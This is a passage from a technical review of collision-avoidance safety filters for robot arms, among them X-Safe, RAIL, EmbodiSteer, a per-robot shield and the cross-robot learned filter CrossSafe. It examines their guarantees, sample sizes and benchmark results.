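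This would also provide some of the missing data. One hundred humanoids behind barriers would accumulate 3,000 hours of operation in 30 hours, and recording every fall would show which changes to the body or software made a difference. Requalification could then focus on those changes. In the meantime, however, the robots could not work beside people, which is one of the main reasons for building humanoids.

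## Safety constraints computed from each robot's own model

Reichwein's safety layer uses fixed limits, which an engineer has to recalculate whenever the arm or its workplace changes. A computer with an accurate description of the robot can do part of this work while the robot is running. For example, X-Safe, the filter for robot arms by Beaudin and colleagues, calculates before each small movement which changes in joint position would make that particular arm hit itself or something nearby.

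X-Safe computes safety constraints in configuration space, the space of all joint positions of a robot. Each pose of an arm with seven joints is a point in a seven-dimensional space. A box on the table corresponds to the region of all poses in which some part of the arm overlaps the box. The same box produces a different region for an arm whose links have different lengths and shapes. The region usually has no practical formula, but a simulator loaded with the arm's description can quickly check whether any single pose lies inside it.

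### How X-Safe checks a movement

1. X-Safe starts with a small box in configuration space around the arm's current pose. The box contains every pose the arm could reach in one step. On a Franka Panda arm, each joint could change by up to 0.015, or just under one degree if the figure is in radians.
2. It picks 1,024 random poses in the box, adds 28 more around the current pose and the proposed one, and has the simulator check them all for collisions.
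3. If few enough of the poses collide, X-Safe accepts the region.
4. Otherwise, it searches along the line from a colliding pose back towards the current pose until it finds a free one. It places a flat boundary there and discards everything beyond. After several cuts, what remains is a polytope, a shape with flat sides. X-Safe then takes new samples inside the polytope and repeats the test, for up to 12 rounds.
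5. Once a polytope has passed, X-Safe shortens the proposed movement, if necessary, so that it ends inside. The direction in configuration space stays the same.
6. If no polytope passes, the arm moves towards the centre of the last one, which takes it away from the obstacles.

The sampling and cutting come from *Superfast Configuration-Space Convex Set Computation on GPUs for Online Motion Planning* (Werner, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which uses a graphics processor to check many poses at once. The polytope is convex, so a straight line in configuration space from the current pose to any other pose in the polytope stays inside it. X-Safe therefore does not need a separate calculation for the path between the two poses.

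Step 5 can shorten even movements that already end inside the polytope. Suppose the box extends 0.015 in some direction, but the polytope ends after 0.006. X-Safe multiplies every movement in that direction by 0.006/0.015, or 0.4. A proposed movement of 0.015 becomes 0.006, which is just inside. A proposed movement of 0.005 was already inside, but X-Safe still reduces it to 0.002. The arm therefore slows down as it approaches an obstacle. Beaudin and colleagues preferred this to cutting off only the excess, because that would leave the arm hovering at the boundary, where the policy would have to work from poses close to a collision.

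### What the guarantee covers

X-Safe comes with a mathematical guarantee about each polytope that passes the test:

probability that (colliding volume / total volume) > ε is at most δ

Beaudin and colleagues set ε to 0.02 and δ to 0.005, so the chance of accepting a polytope with more than 2% of its volume in collision should be at most 0.5%.

This limits the fraction of the polytope that collides, not the chance that the robot hits something. The two are close only if the robot chooses its next pose uniformly at random from the polytope, and a policy doesn't do that. A robot reaching for a can between two boxes moves close to the boxes on purpose. If the colliding 2% were a thin strip next to the can, the policy might choose poses in that strip much more than 2% of the time.

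Beaudin and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because the robot takes only one action from each polytope. This is a weak argument, since a single choice can be as biased as many. Their other argument is better, because the 28 extra samples surround the policy's proposed movement, so X-Safe samples most densely where the arm is likely to go. They also say that tests on more tasks, policies and robots would be useful.

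Checking the final movement directly would also help. Werner and colleagues used their polytopes to plan whole paths, then checked each path at closely spaced points and cut the polytopes further if they found a collision. The published X-Safe procedure doesn't include this step, but it already checks about a thousand poses, so checking a few more would add little work.

The guarantee also weakens as the robot keeps moving. For n movements, the chance that at least one polytope breaks the 2% limit is at most n × δ, which is 4% for eight movements. An average filtered episode in the Panda test took 1,057 steps, for which the formula gives more than 500%. A probability can't exceed 100%, so the formula provides no useful limit for an episode of that length.

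### Too few samples for the stated confidence

The guarantee requires a minimum number of random samples, M:

M ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / (ε × τ²)

The setting τ, which determines how strict the test is, was 0.5. Beaudin and colleagues' formula then gives 2 × 5.30 / (0.02 × 0.25), or about 2,120 samples, but their settings list only 1,024, less than half that number. With 1,024 samples, the formula supports a δ of only 0.077 instead of 0.005. Keeping δ at 0.005 would mean raising ε to about 0.041, so that up to 4.1% of the volume could collide.

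The original method needs even more samples. A polytope that fails is cut and tested again, and each test is another chance to pass by luck. Werner and colleagues therefore divide δ between the rounds and increase the number of samples with each round. With X-Safe's settings, their rule would require about 2,320 samples in the first round and 4,310 in the twelfth. X-Safe also divides δ between the rounds, but uses 1,024 samples in every round.

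The shortfall is less serious than it looks from these figures, because the formula is conservative. A polytope passes if at most M(1 − τ)ε samples collide, which is 10 out of 1,024. If exactly 2% of the volume were in collision, about 20 samples would collide on average, and the exact binomial probability of 10 or fewer is about 0.8%. That is not far above the 0.5% target for one round, but there can be 12 rounds. The stated guarantee therefore doesn't follow from the published settings. Taking more samples would fix this but slow the filter.

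### RAIL, the rival filter

Beaudin and colleagues compared X-Safe with *RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024), a filter for policies that learn from demonstrations. RAIL calculates a volume certain to contain everything the arm will sweep through in its next stretch of movement, and checks that no obstacle overlaps it. It also looks for a backup plan that would bring the arm to a safe stop from the end of that stretch. If either check fails, the arm follows the last backup plan that passed.

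RAIL's calculation covers the whole continuous movement, whereas X-Safe relies on samples. The trade-off is that RAIL overestimates the space the arm needs, which makes working among closely packed objects harder.

Both filters had to supervise the same kind of policy on the same task, in which a simulated Panda picks a can out of a cluttered bin and drops it in another. Beaudin and colleagues ran 200 episodes of up to 2,000 steps and reported these averages:

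| | Success | Time steps in collision | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 73.3% | 31.3% | 911 |
| With RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% | 1,245 |
| With X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% | 1,057 |

X-Safe changed the policy's action more often than RAIL (in 54.2% of time steps versus 22.5%) but reduced its success rate less (by about 7 percentage points versus about 20).

The paper's text gives X-Safe's collision rate as 0.02%, but its table gives 0.04%. The table also lists 0.02 as the standard error, so someone may have copied the wrong number. Over roughly 211,000 time steps, the two rates correspond to about 42 and 85 steps in collision. Both rates are far below the 2% that Beaudin and colleagues expected from their guarantee.

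RAIL did better on this task in its developers' own tests. Jung and colleagues reported that success fell from 78% to 68%, with no collisions. Differences between the two sets of episodes may explain the gap, but X-Safe's advantage over RAIL has been shown in only one comparison, by X-Safe's developers.

Jung and colleagues also used a better measure, the share of episodes in which the robot finished the task without breaking any safety rule. The unfiltered policy did this in only 58% of episodes, because it had learned to push the clutter aside. Adding the RAIL filter raised this to 68%, though it lowered the overall success rate. Across policies with different settings, however, the change in safe success ranged from a gain of 16 points to a loss of 18. Beaudin and colleagues do not report this measure, and some of the successes in their 73.3% probably involved collisions. If so, the 7-point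 drop exaggerates X-Safe's disadvantage for anyone who wouldn't accept a collision anyway.

### When the fallback gets the robot stuck

On the Panda, X-Safe used its fallback, a move towards the polytope's centre, in about 4% of time steps. A fixed arm, unlike a biped, can usually stop safely, but when Beaudin and colleagues replaced the fallback with a stop, success fell from 66% to 44% because the arm stopped next to an obstacle and stayed there.

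Moving away has its own problem, which appeared on a physical arm, the UFactory xArm7. Beaudin and colleagues trained a policy on 100 demonstrations without obstacles, then put a cylinder in its usual path. They made 25 runs in each setting:

| | Successful runs | Runs with a collision | Average time if successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | 16 (64%) | – | 48.9 s |
| Obstacle, no filter | 13 (52%) | 25 | 53.7 s |
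| Obstacle, with X-Safe | 11 (44%) | 0 | 96.6 s |

The unfiltered arm hit the cylinder every time, sometimes lightly and sometimes hard enough to knock it over. X-Safe prevented all of these collisions. The remaining failures came from a loop in which the fallback moved the arm away from the cylinder and the policy moved it back.

Two fewer runs succeeded with X-Safe, too small a difference to tell whether it made failure more likely. Collisions fell from 25 to none, which is much too large a drop to be chance, but a true collision rate as high as 11% would still produce 25 runs without a collision about one time in 20. There were also no collisions in another 20 runs, in which a camera estimated the cylinder's position and the software modelled the cylinder as 2 mm larger to allow for error.

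Beaudin and colleagues added a safety margin for the physical arm. X-Safe switched to the fallback whenever a movement would end too close to the polytope's boundary, even if the polytope check had passed. The hardware result therefore applies to a more cautious filter than the one used in simulation. They also had a person try to steer the xArm7 into obstacles by remote control. In the examples they describe, X-Safe kept the arm clear of obstacles, including when a new one appeared partway through in the simulator's copy of the scene.

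X-Safe used the same number of samples and the same statistical settings on the Panda and the xArm7, which supports the claim that it needs little tuning. But both arms have seven joints and a fixed base, so the tests show transfer only between fairly similar robots.

### Correcting the policy while it plans

A filter applied to a finished plan can only shorten or replace it. *EmbodiSteer* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses the robot's description while the policy is still forming the plan. It starts with a policy that controls only the gripper. People can train such a policy with a handheld gripper and no robot, and it can then direct many different arms, but its plans don't account for where the elbow goes.

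The policy is a diffusion policy, which begins with random movements and turns them into a plan by removing the noise in 16 steps. EmbodiSteer stores the unfinished plan as joint positions of the robot that will carry it out. At each step, it does the following:

- It calculates where those joint positions would put the gripper, and passes the result to the policy.
- The policy removes some noise from the gripper's path, as it would for any robot.
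- EmbodiSteer converts the change back into joint movements for this arm.
- It compares the arm, which it represents as a set of spheres, with the known obstacles. If any part of the arm is too close, it adjusts the joints.

The adjustment Δq is the solution of a small optimisation problem:

minimise ½ ΔqᵀHΔq, subject to ∇h · Δq ≥ γ(d − h)

Here h is the arm's clearance from the obstacles, d is the clearance it should have, and γ sets the strength of the correction. The matrix H penalizes joint movements that disturb the gripper. If the arm has 3 cm of clearance and should have 5 cm, then with γ = 1 the adjustment has to gain 2 cm while disturbing the gripper as little as possible.

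This gives a good direction to move in, but Wang and colleagues state explicitly that collisions can still happen. The formula uses a linear approximation of how clearance changes, and EmbodiSteer limits the size of each adjustment.

### Nine arms and one stubborn failure

Wang and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated arms, far more than Beaudin and colleagues. The policies had never controlled any of these arms or encountered the obstacles. Across three tasks, the method raised success from 35.7% to 64.2% and reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 57.6% to 11.5%. Correcting the plan only after the policy had finished it gave 57.0% success and collisions in 17.9% of episodes, so starting earlier helped somewhat.

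The averages conceal large differences between arms. These are four of the 27 combinations of arm and task:

| Arm and task | Success without → with EmbodiSteer | Collisions without → with EmbodiSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Panda, placing toast | 46% → 82% | 54% → 3% |
| Kinova Gen3 (six joints), turning on a tap | 73% → 90% | 41% → 7% |
| UR5, making coffee | 8% → 28% | 85% → 3% |
| Rizon4, turning on a tap | 12% → 15% | 88% → 88% |

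The averages don't show the problems on two of the robots. On the Rizon4, the correction prevented no collisions at the tap, although it worked well on most of the other robots. On the UR5, it prevented nearly all the collisions, but the arm still rarely made the coffee.

The number of joints does not explain the differences. The three arms with six joints averaged 63% success and 8% collisions, and the six arms with seven joints averaged 65% and 13%, even though an arm with seven joints can usually move its elbow while its gripper stays still and most arms with six cannot. The combination of arm, task and obstacle seems to matter more.

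Wang and colleagues also ran 60 trials with obstacles on two physical robots, a UR5 and a Panda. Filtering the policy raised the number of successful trials from 25 to 47 and cut the number with a collision from 58 to 4. The obstacles could move when hit, so the unfiltered policy could still complete a trial after a collision.

These collision rates are not comparable with X-Safe's 0.04%, which is a share of time steps. One brief collision is enough for an episode to count in EmbodiSteer's figures, but it would add very little to X-Safe's. An engineer could use both methods, with EmbodiSteer improving the plan and X-Safe checking each movement before the arm makes it.

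### A separate shield for each robot

X-Safe and EmbodiSteer deal with collisions and largely ignore what else a particular body can and cannot do. Zhong and colleagues at the company Guangdong Bifang Intelligent Control Technology propose a broader set of checks. They share perception and prediction between robots but not safety limits, because they worry that a model trained on pooled data would learn values between those of different robots.

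In their design, a policy or planner suggests up to 16 possible movements. A shared forward model predicts what each would lead to over the next two seconds, and a learned program ranks them by likely progress and risk. A shield then removes every movement that fails any of eight checks:

- The robot's whole body stays clear of obstacles.
- Its joints stay within their range.
- Speeds and accelerations stay within their limits.
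- The robot remains stable.
- Slopes and steps are no steeper or higher than it can manage.
- It could still brake safely at the end of the movement.
- It does not hit itself.
- It stays out of forbidden areas.

The robot carries out the best-ranked movement that the shield has not rejected, so the ranking can never override a rejection. The shield is ordinary code with no learned parts, and it uses the exact specification of one robot.

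Zhong and colleagues considered giving collisions a large penalty in the ranking instead. They rejected this because a very inaccurate model could still rank a dangerous movement first, however large the penalty. For example, they set their own risk predictor's threshold to catch 90% of collisions on one set of data, and it missed 14% on another. The 14% figure needs some caution because the paper reports that random guesses with the same kind of threshold missed 88%, when they should miss about 10%.

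Speed is another reason to keep the shield separate. On the robot's own computer, the shield took 14 milliseconds and a full decision typically took 590 milliseconds. A robot moving at 1 m/s travels 1.4 cm while the shield runs and 59 cm during a full decision. The robot therefore doesn't wait for the ranking, and the shield still applies if the ranking arrives too late.

If the shield rejects every movement, the robot works through a fallback order:

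1. Stop, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified for this robot.
2. Back up to the last position from which a permitted movement existed.
3. Plan again, with more suggestions and a shorter horizon.
4. Ask a person to take over.

The braking check in the list of eight is meant to keep the first of these available. Without that check, the robot could make a movement that was safe in itself but left it too close to a wall to stop in time.

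### Results from LIBERO-Long

Zhong and colleagues tested the design on LIBERO-Long, a simulated benchmark of ten long manipulation tasks, with 600 episodes for each version.

| | Success | Collision | Robot got stuck | Person stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% | 21% |
| With a simple collision check | 53% | 11% | 14% | 17% |
| With the shield | 55% | 4% | 17% | 15% |
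| With the ranking | 59% | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| With both | 62% | 3% | 9% | 12% |

The shield accounts for most of the reduction in collisions, but it also made the robot get stuck more often. Adding the ranking solved that problem because the robot could then choose the most useful of the permitted movements. The full design's success rate was 7 percentage points higher than the shield's alone, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.014).

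The full design's 3-point lead in success over the ranking alone could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.29), as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. The collision results matter more for safety. The full design had about 18 collisions in 600 episodes and the ranking alone had about 54, a difference far too large to be chance. Some collisions remained even with the shield, and Zhong and colleagues caution that it can exclude only the hazards included in its model of the robot and the surroundings.

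They tested no physical robot and report no comparison between bodies. They planned an experiment with data from several robots but postponed it. LIBERO-Long's tasks are for a robot arm, so they would hardly have tested the checks for slopes, steps and legged balance. The argument for a separate shield for each robot is persuasive, but these results neither confirm it nor show how much work a new shield would take.

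### What each method needs for a new robot

| Method | Stays the same | Supplied for each robot | Robots tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Safe | Sampling, cutting and statistical settings | Description file, largest joint change per step | Simulated Panda, physical xArm7 |
| RAIL | Check of the swept volume and the backup plan | Link shapes, joint limits, highest acceleration of each joint | Simulated and physical Panda, simulated point robot in a maze |
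| EmbodiSteer | Gripper policy and correction formula | Links and joints, collision spheres | Nine simulated arms, physical UR5 and Panda |
| Zhong and colleagues' shield | The list of eight checks | Full specification, verified braking manoeuvre | No comparison between robots |

Description files already exist for most commercial arms, but some other entries have to be measured. Jung and colleagues estimated each joint's highest acceleration from recorded demonstrations and added a small margin. Beaudin and colleagues based the largest joint change on the size of the policy's typical actions, so a new policy on the same arm could require a new value.

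All four methods also need an accurate description of the surroundings, which no robot's file can provide. Werner and colleagues assume that the simulator never classes a pose as safe when it would collide in reality, and that obstacles stay still while the robot plans and moves. Wang and colleagues tested what happens when the first assumption fails by giving EmbodiSteer wrong positions and sizes for the obstacles in the coffee task, with typical errors of 10 mm and 3°. Collisions rose from 2.8% to 6.8% of episodes, and success fell from 57.2% to 44.6%. People are a harder case because they move, and Beaudin and colleagues leave them for future work.

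A description of shape also leaves out weight. If two identical arms held identical pans, one empty and one full of water, X-Safe would calculate the same safe region for both, because it checks only whether poses collide. The arm with the full pan might take longer to slow down and so overshoot the pose X-Safe had approved. Zhong and colleagues' shield includes a braking check that could prevent this, but only if someone had measured how the arm brakes with a full pan.

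## One learned safety filter for several robots

X-Safe and EmbodiSteer use each robot's own description to work out what is safe for it. Tabbara and colleagues instead trained one safety filter, CrossSafe, for several robots. They hypothesise that most of the reasoning needed to avoid a hazard is the same for every robot. Any arm has to detect a box on the table, recognise that it should not hit the box, and choose roughly which way to go around. The arm's body determines which joint movements will take it that way safely. Zhong and colleagues reject this kind of sharing for safety limits, so CrossSafe is a useful test of their objection.

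### When a collision becomes unavoidable

CrossSafe is based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method for finding the states from which a system can no longer avoid failure. The method starts with a safety margin h(s), which is negative if the robot has failed in state s. In CrossSafe, h is the distance from the obstacle to the nearest part of the robot or of anything it is holding.

The value V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it acts as safely as it can:

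V(s) = min{h(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))}

Here f gives the state that follows action a. V is the smaller of the present margin and the value of the best next state the robot can reach. If V is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does.

Suppose Robots A and B, from the stopping example, are each 0.3 m from a wall and moving towards it at 1 m/s. Ignore their reaction times. The safest action is to brake as hard as possible, so

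V = distance − speed²/(2 × braking rate)

For Robot A, which brakes at 5 m/s², V is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 m. For Robot B, which brakes at 1 m/s², V is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 m. Both robots have the same margin at this moment, but Robot B is certain to hit the wall. The table applies the first formula to Robot B in half-second steps. Negative distances show how far past the wall's surface the robot would have travelled if nothing had stopped it.

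| Time | Speed | Margin h | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1 m/s | 0.3 m | min{0.3, −0.2} = −0.2 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.5 m/s | −0.075 m | min{−0.075, −0.2} = −0.2 m |
| 1 s | 0 m/s | −0.2 m | −0.2 m |

The calculation runs from the bottom row to the top. In it, h represents the wall and is the same for both robots, while f represents each robot's body.

For simple systems, a computer can calculate V at every point on a grid. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, did this for a car with three state variables, using 200 values of each, which gives eight million points. A robot with two six-jointed arms has 12 joint positions and 12 joint speeds. A grid with 200 values of each would have about 10⁵⁵ points, so Tabbara and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate V.

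### What the learnable version leaves out

The exact formula is hard to learn from. *λ-Reachability* (2026), a paper on humanoid safety, explains that updating an estimate with it does not reliably shrink the errors. The usual remedy is to add a discount γ between 0 and 1:

V(s) = (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × min{h(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))}

Each update now shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. The result approaches the exact value as γ approaches 1 but is only an approximation for smaller γ, as the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out.

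Tabbara and colleagues set γ to 0.9 and ran 25 control steps per second. With these settings, the discounted formula gives Robot B a positive value until it is about 0.23 m from the wall, although it needs 0.5 m to stop. If it started braking there, it would hit the wall at about 0.73 m/s. This happens because Robot B takes 25 steps to stop, and by then the margin has a weight of only 0.9²⁵, or 7%. Robot A stops in five steps, so the formula puts its limit at 0.08 m, close to the correct 0.1 m.

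The arms in CrossSafe probably stop much faster than Robot B, so the error would be smaller for them. But a single discount for all robots underestimates the danger most for the robots that are slowest to stop. Raising γ to 0.99 would move Robot B's limit to 0.46 m, though learning would probably take longer.

### How the body enters the network

CrossSafe builds on HoloBrain-0, an existing model for controlling robots. Tabbara and colleagues left its encoders unchanged during training. The encoders divide the images from three cameras into 1,200 patches, each with a position in space. They also produce one token, a list of 256 numbers, for each moving link of the robot. A gripper counts as one link.

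CrossSafe adds more information to each link's token:

- the link's position relative to the base of its arm, divided by the arm's reach
- its orientation, and how fast it is moving and turning
- its place in the chain from the base to the gripper
- which arm it belongs to and how far the gripper is open

Dividing distances by the arm's reach gives similar poses similar values on arms of different sizes. An elbow 0.3 m from the base of an arm with a 0.6 m reach gets the same value as one 0.5 m from the base of an arm with a 1 m reach. The network uses the speed of each link because the same joint speed moves the end of a longer link faster. At 1 radian per second, the end of a 0.3 m link moves at 0.3 m/s and the end of a 0.6 m link at 0.6 m/s.

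Each link's token then collects information from the image patches through attention, which weights each patch partly by what it shows and partly by its distance and direction from the link. These distances are not divided by reach, so the network can still distinguish a 2 cm gap between an elbow and a box from a 20 cm gap.

A part of the network called the critic estimates the value of a proposed action. For each link, it calculates how the action would move the link and scores the link. It then combines the scores, giving the most weight to the link in most danger. If the result is zero or more, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, a learned safe policy takes over for that step, and the planner makes a new plan from wherever the robot ends up.

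The safe policy applies the same small function to each joint's token to produce one change in that joint's angle. The number of outputs therefore matches the number of joints, so arms with six and seven joints can use the same network. The robot's description file supplies each joint's speed limit.

The number of joints still has a small effect on the critic, because its method of combining link scores gives a slightly lower result when there are more links. If every link had the same score, the combined score would be about 0.05 lower for a robot with 16 links than for one with 14, which would make the filter a little more cautious. A network trained only on robots with 14 links could not have learned to correct for this.

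### Five robots, each left out in turn

Tabbara and colleagues used five simulated robots, each with two arms: the Piper, Franka-Panda, ARX-X5, UR5-WSG and Aloha-AgileX. The Franka has seven joints per arm and the others have six. The five tasks were putting bread in a basket, putting a container on a plate, putting a burger and fries in place, stacking two blocks, and stacking two bowls. In every test, a box of about 11 × 15 × 12 cm stood between the object and its destination. The planner had no information about the box, so without a filter it often drove the arm into the box.

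They trained five copies of the filter, each on four of the robots, and tested every copy on all five. They ran 50 episodes for each combination of robot and task. An episode counted as a collision if the arm, or something it held, touched the box.

| | Collision | Success | Steps changed by the filter | Average contact force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 64.1% | 32.2% | – | 179.6 N |
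| With CrossSafe, robots used in training | 39.8% | 23.7% | 13.2% | 113.6 N |
| With CrossSafe, held-out robots | 49.8% | 29.4% | 9.2% | 102.9 N |

The filter therefore kept more than half of its benefit on robots it had not trained on. Collisions fell in 19 of the 25 held-out combinations of robot and task. But about half of held-out episodes still included a collision, which is far too many for a filter that has to protect people.

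The force figures count an episode without a collision as zero. Dividing them by the collision rates gives roughly 280 N per collision for the planner alone and, with the filter, 285 N for the training robots and 207 N for the held-out ones. On the training robots, the filter prevented some collisions but did not make the rest gentler.

The success figures include episodes in which the robot hit the box but still finished the task. When the unfiltered ARX-X5 stacked blocks, it collided in 82% of episodes and succeeded in 72%, so it did both in at least 54%. Tabbara and colleagues do not report how often a robot succeeded without a collision, but the drop in success probably overstates how much the filter hurts performance, as with X-Safe.

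### Large differences between robots

The averages hide very different results for individual robots. Each cell in this table gives the collision rate, then the success rate.

| Robot | Planner alone | Filter trained on this robot and three others | Filter trained only on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piper | 51.6%, 26.8% | 29.3%, 22.6% | 56.0%, 29.2% |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0%, 40.4% | 57.1%, 28.0% | 60.4%, 45.2% |
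| ARX-X5 | 75.2%, 32.8% | 42.5%, 27.9% | 40.0%, 30.0% |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2%, 37.2% | 56.9%, 37.6% | 48.4%, 38.8% |
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4%, 24.0% | 13.3%, 2.2% | 44.4%, 4.0% |

The filter's benefit on the Piper disappeared when the Piper was held out of training. The Franka improved even though it has seven joints and the filter had trained only on arms with six. Both changes are small. If the 250 episodes per robot were independent, a difference as large as the Piper's would occur by chance about a third of the time, and one as large as the Franka's about a fifth of the time. The scenes were the same with and without the filter, so a scene-by-scene comparison could be more precise, but Tabbara and colleagues do not publish one.

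The ARX-X5 and UR5 had fewer collisions when they were held out of training than when they were included. Training on a robot is unlikely to make the filter worse for that robot, so the random differences between training runs are probably large. Each held-out result comes from a single run.

On the Aloha, the filter prevented many collisions but also cut the success rate from 24.0% to 4.0% when the robot was held out of training, and to 2.2% when it was included. Across the other four robots, held-out success rose slightly, from 34.3% to 35.8%, so the overall drop in held-out success comes entirely from the Aloha.

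### Does describing the body help?

Tabbara and colleagues removed parts of the network to find out which ones mattered. The versions in the first four rows all kept HoloBrain-0's token for each link, so they all still received some information about the robot's body.

| Version | Training robots: collision, success | Held-out robots: collision, success | Held-out Franka: collision |
|---|---|---|---|
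| Neither addition | 38.3%, 31.3% | 51.5%, 35.0% | 76.0% |
| Extra link information only | 45.4%, 23.8% | 53.4%, 30.0% | 79.2% |
| Attention based on distance only | 37.1%, 26.0% | 49.7%, 23.3% | 66.4% |
| Both (CrossSafe) | 39.8%, 23.7% | 49.8%, 29.4% | 60.4% |
| End effector only | 50.4%, 17.0% | 53.8%, 16.7% | 62.8% |

On the held-out Franka, only the full version, among the first four, had a lower collision rate than the planner alone, which collided in 66.0% of runs. This supports the idea that a detailed description helps most when the new body is unlike those in training, but the evidence comes from one robot and one training run per version. Averaged over the held-out robots, the version with neither addition had nearly the same collision rate as the full version and succeeded more often. On the training robots, it did slightly better than the full version on both measures.

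The last row is X-VLA-Safe, a version that receives only the position and orientation of each gripper. Its safe policy outputs gripper movements, which a separate program converts into joint movements. Tabbara and colleagues also changed the encoder from HoloBrain-0 to X-VLA, which does not give image patches explicit positions in space. The weaker average could come from the lack of information about the arm's links, the lack of patch positions, the different output or the encoder itself, so it does not establish that a filter needs to know about the rest of the arm.

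Its results for individual robots are also hard to interpret. On the held-out Franka, X-VLA-Safe reduced collisions to 62.8% without any link information. On the held-out Piper, it reduced them to 23.2%, well below CrossSafe's 56.0%, but success also fell from 26.8% to 5.6%. The Piper may have hit the box less often because it reached the box less often.

A cleaner test would keep HoloBrain-0 and everything else the same but give the network the wrong robot's link information. If the filter worked just as well on a UR5 when given the Piper's link information, it would not be using that information.

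### Training on four robots or on one

Tabbara and colleagues also trained five filters, each on a single robot. When these filters were tested on other robots, the robots collided in 54.4% of episodes, compared with 49.8% for the filters trained on four robots. The difference is in the direction they hypothesized, but the standard deviation between filters was about eight percentage points in both groups. Some of that spread arises because some robots are easier to protect than others.

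| Unseen robot | Collisions, filters trained on one robot | Collisions, filter trained on four |
|---|---|---|
| Piper | 45.8% | 56.0% |
| Franka-Panda | 67.8% | 60.4% |
| ARX-X5 | 59.5% | 40.0% |
| UR5-WSG | 63.9% | 48.4% |
| Aloha-AgileX | 34.8% | 44.4% |

The filters trained on four robots did better on three of the five unseen robots. They also started with more data. Tabbara and colleagues recorded 100 starting episodes per robot, so a filter for four robots began with 400 and a filter for one began with 100. Giving every filter 400 starting episodes would help separate the benefit of variety from that of more data.

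### How new the held-out robots were

CrossSafe was not trained on the held-out robot, but its encoder, HoloBrain-0, may have been, as Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge. This seems likely because they used a version of HoloBrain-0 made for RoboTwin 2.0, the simulator that supplied all five robots. So even when the Piper or the Franka was held out, the encoder may have already learned to represent it.

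The robots are also fairly alike. Each has two jointed arms with grippers, and their joint counts differ by at most one per arm. The obstacle was always the same motionless box. These tests provide no evidence about how the filter would work on a wheeled base or a humanoid, or when a person walks into the workspace.

Timing would be a problem on a physical robot. A full calculation took 73 milliseconds on the graphics processor used in the tests, but the robot needs a new command every 40 milliseconds. A simulation can pause during the calculation, but a real arm moving at 0.5 m/s would travel almost 4 cm, so it would need a faster network or a larger safety margin. Nobody has yet reported a hardware test of CrossSafe.

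The filter has no formal guarantee either. Tabbara and colleagues suggest measuring the critic's errors on more examples and using them to set a more cautious threshold, which could give a guarantee that holds with a known probability. For a new robot, those examples would probably have to come from that robot, since the critic evidently made different errors on the Piper than on the ARX-X5. Until then, an engineer could add a shield like Zhong and colleagues' after the learned filter.

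### Related tests on other robots

Tabbara and colleagues believe that CrossSafe is the first learned filter trained jointly on several robots and tested on robots left out of its training. Nobody seems to have published a second such test. The most similar studies either vary something other than the robot's body or transfer something other than a learned filter.

*One Filter to Deploy Them All* (Lin, Peng and Bansal, 2024) also used Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, but on a single physical robot, the four-legged Unitree Go1. One filter protected it under many different controllers, including a person who was trying to steer it into obstacles. The filter uses a simplified model of the robot and treats any difference between the model and the real movement as a disturbance pushing the robot towards a collision. It estimates the size of this disturbance from the robot's recent movements, so it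 can allow for a slippery floor. The same idea might help with small differences between bodies, such as worn motors, but the experiments did not include another robot.

Researchers have done more work on navigation policies for several bodies. *X-Nav* (2025) describes a policy trained on randomly generated robots, which then controlled wheeled and four-legged robots that were not in its training. It infers the type of body from the robot's internal sensors. *EA-Nav* (2026) takes body size as an input. In tests with a wheeled TurtleBot and a four-legged Unitree Go2, it chose more open paths for larger bodies and kept collision rates low where competing methods got worse. Both policies learn to move safely as part of reaching a goal, so an engineer cannot attach either one to a different policy as a filter.

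*CeDR-Nav* (2026) instead trains a separate policy for each robot from existing demonstrations. One reason is that an earlier method of adapting a policy to a new robot relied on a conservative outline around the body, which works poorly when the new robot's shape is very different from the original's.

Limits calculated for one arm can also carry over to a similar arm. In *FeasibleCap* (2026), people recorded demonstrations without a robot while software warned them about movements that a chosen arm could not make. A physical Realman RM75 reproduced 8 out of 10 demonstrations recorded with its own limits and 7 out of 10 recorded with the Franka's. Ten attempts with each set of limits are too few to show whether the difference is real. Both arms have seven joints and similar workspaces. The test measured whether the arm could perform the movements and did not assess their safety.

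### Learning a constraint from one robot's behaviour

Another approach is to learn what a robot should avoid by watching one that already avoids it. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, which was not allowed to go more than three units backwards from its starting area. A network learned this limit from demonstrations. Anwar and colleagues then used it to train an Ant with two disabled legs and a simple robot called Point, which had a different task. Both performed about as well as an expert that knew the real limit. Constraints learned by two other methods also prevented violations, but they ruled out so much else that the robots did worse than if they had ignored the limit.

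For the transfer to Point, the researchers had to retrain the network using only the robot's position on the floor, because most of the 113 numbers that describe Ant's state have no meaning for Point. This worked because the limit was a line on the floor, which is in the same place for every robot. The two floor coordinates that the robots share would not be enough to express a limit on where an elbow may go.

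Qadri and colleagues identified a more general difficulty. A careful robot avoids obstacles and every state from which a collision is unavoidable, and safe demonstrations alone don't show which states are which. They proved that, under ideal conditions, learning from such demonstrations recovers the states where V is negative for the robot that gave them. In their simulations of two cars avoiding the same round obstacle, the learned region was larger for the car that turned and changed speed less easily.

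At 1 m/s, demonstrations from Robot B would teach a network to stay at least 0.5 m from a wall. Robot A could follow that rule, but it would keep five times the distance it needs. Demonstrations from Robot A would teach a distance of 0.1 m. According to Qadri and colleagues' analysis, a constraint from a very agile robot need not make a less agile one too cautious, because the second robot's policy can learn to brake early enough. But a filter that intervenes only at the boundary would start braking Robot B 0.1 m away, and the robot would hit the wall at about 0.89 m/s.

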